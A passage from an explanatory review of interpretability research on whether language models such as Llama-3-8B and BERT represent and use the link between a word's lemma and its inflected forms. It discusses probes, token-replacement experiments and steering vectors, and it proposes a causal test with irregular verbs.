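The filters still work when Feucht and colleagues reduce them to 256 of 4,096 dimensions. This could help explain how a model can link the forms of a lemma and still show near-zero selectivity. If the link occupies a small part of the vector, a linear probe can use the rest to tell "walk" from "walked" and memorise a random label for each. But closeness to "dancing" describes only the geometry of the vectors. Feucht and colleagues did not put the resulting vector back into the model to see whether it would continue the text as it does after "dancing".

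### Whether the model uses the link

Reif and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on combined vectors. They removed about 10,000 inflected and capitalised words from its vocabulary and replaced each with its base form plus an offset, for both input and output. They trained the offsets briefly and left the rest of the model unchanged. Average performance on nine benchmarks fell only from 62.9 to 62.1, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 66.5% to 58.2%. In the 2026 version, Reif and colleagues also apply the method during pretraining, and free up between 10% and 40% of the vocabulary.

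So the later layers can work with "walk" plus a past-tense offset in place of "walked", but this doesn't show that they divide the ordinary embedding of "walked" this way. The choice of words also helped performance, because Reif and colleagues kept the original vectors for all derived words and for words that had failed the Patchscopes test. Without the filter for failed words, average performance was 1.6 points lower. In addition, a model that confuses "walk" with "walked" can still answer many benchmark questions correctly.

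In the later version of their paper, Li and Subramani added steering vectors to the models' internal states to try to shift a word from one inflection to another. They conclude that inflection occupies a compact part of those states that researchers can manipulate. They did not steer lemmas, and they measured success by whether the probe's prediction changed. They acknowledge that this does not show whether the model's own output would change.

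For a linear probe, such a change is easy to produce. Let w_A and w_B be the weights for two inflections, and add a steering vector v, multiplied by a strength s, to a word's vector. The score for A then rises relative to the score for B by

s(w_A − w_B)·v,

which is the same amount for every word. As long as (w_A − w_B)·v is positive, a large enough s will make the probe prefer A to B, even if the model never uses that direction. The experiment can therefore show that the probe responds consistently to a shift, but it can't show that the model does.

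There is better evidence that models use inflection. Li and Subramani cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues, who found that BERT relies on a linear representation of singular and plural when it makes verbs agree with nouns. A comparable test for lemmas would subtract the model's vector for "go" from its vector for "think", add the result to its vector for "went", and compare the model's next-word predictions with those it makes after "thought". These verbs are irregular, so a spelling rule would not help. If the predictions matched across many such pairs, and matched much less when two unrelated words replaced "go" and "think", the model would be using the link between a lemma's forms.
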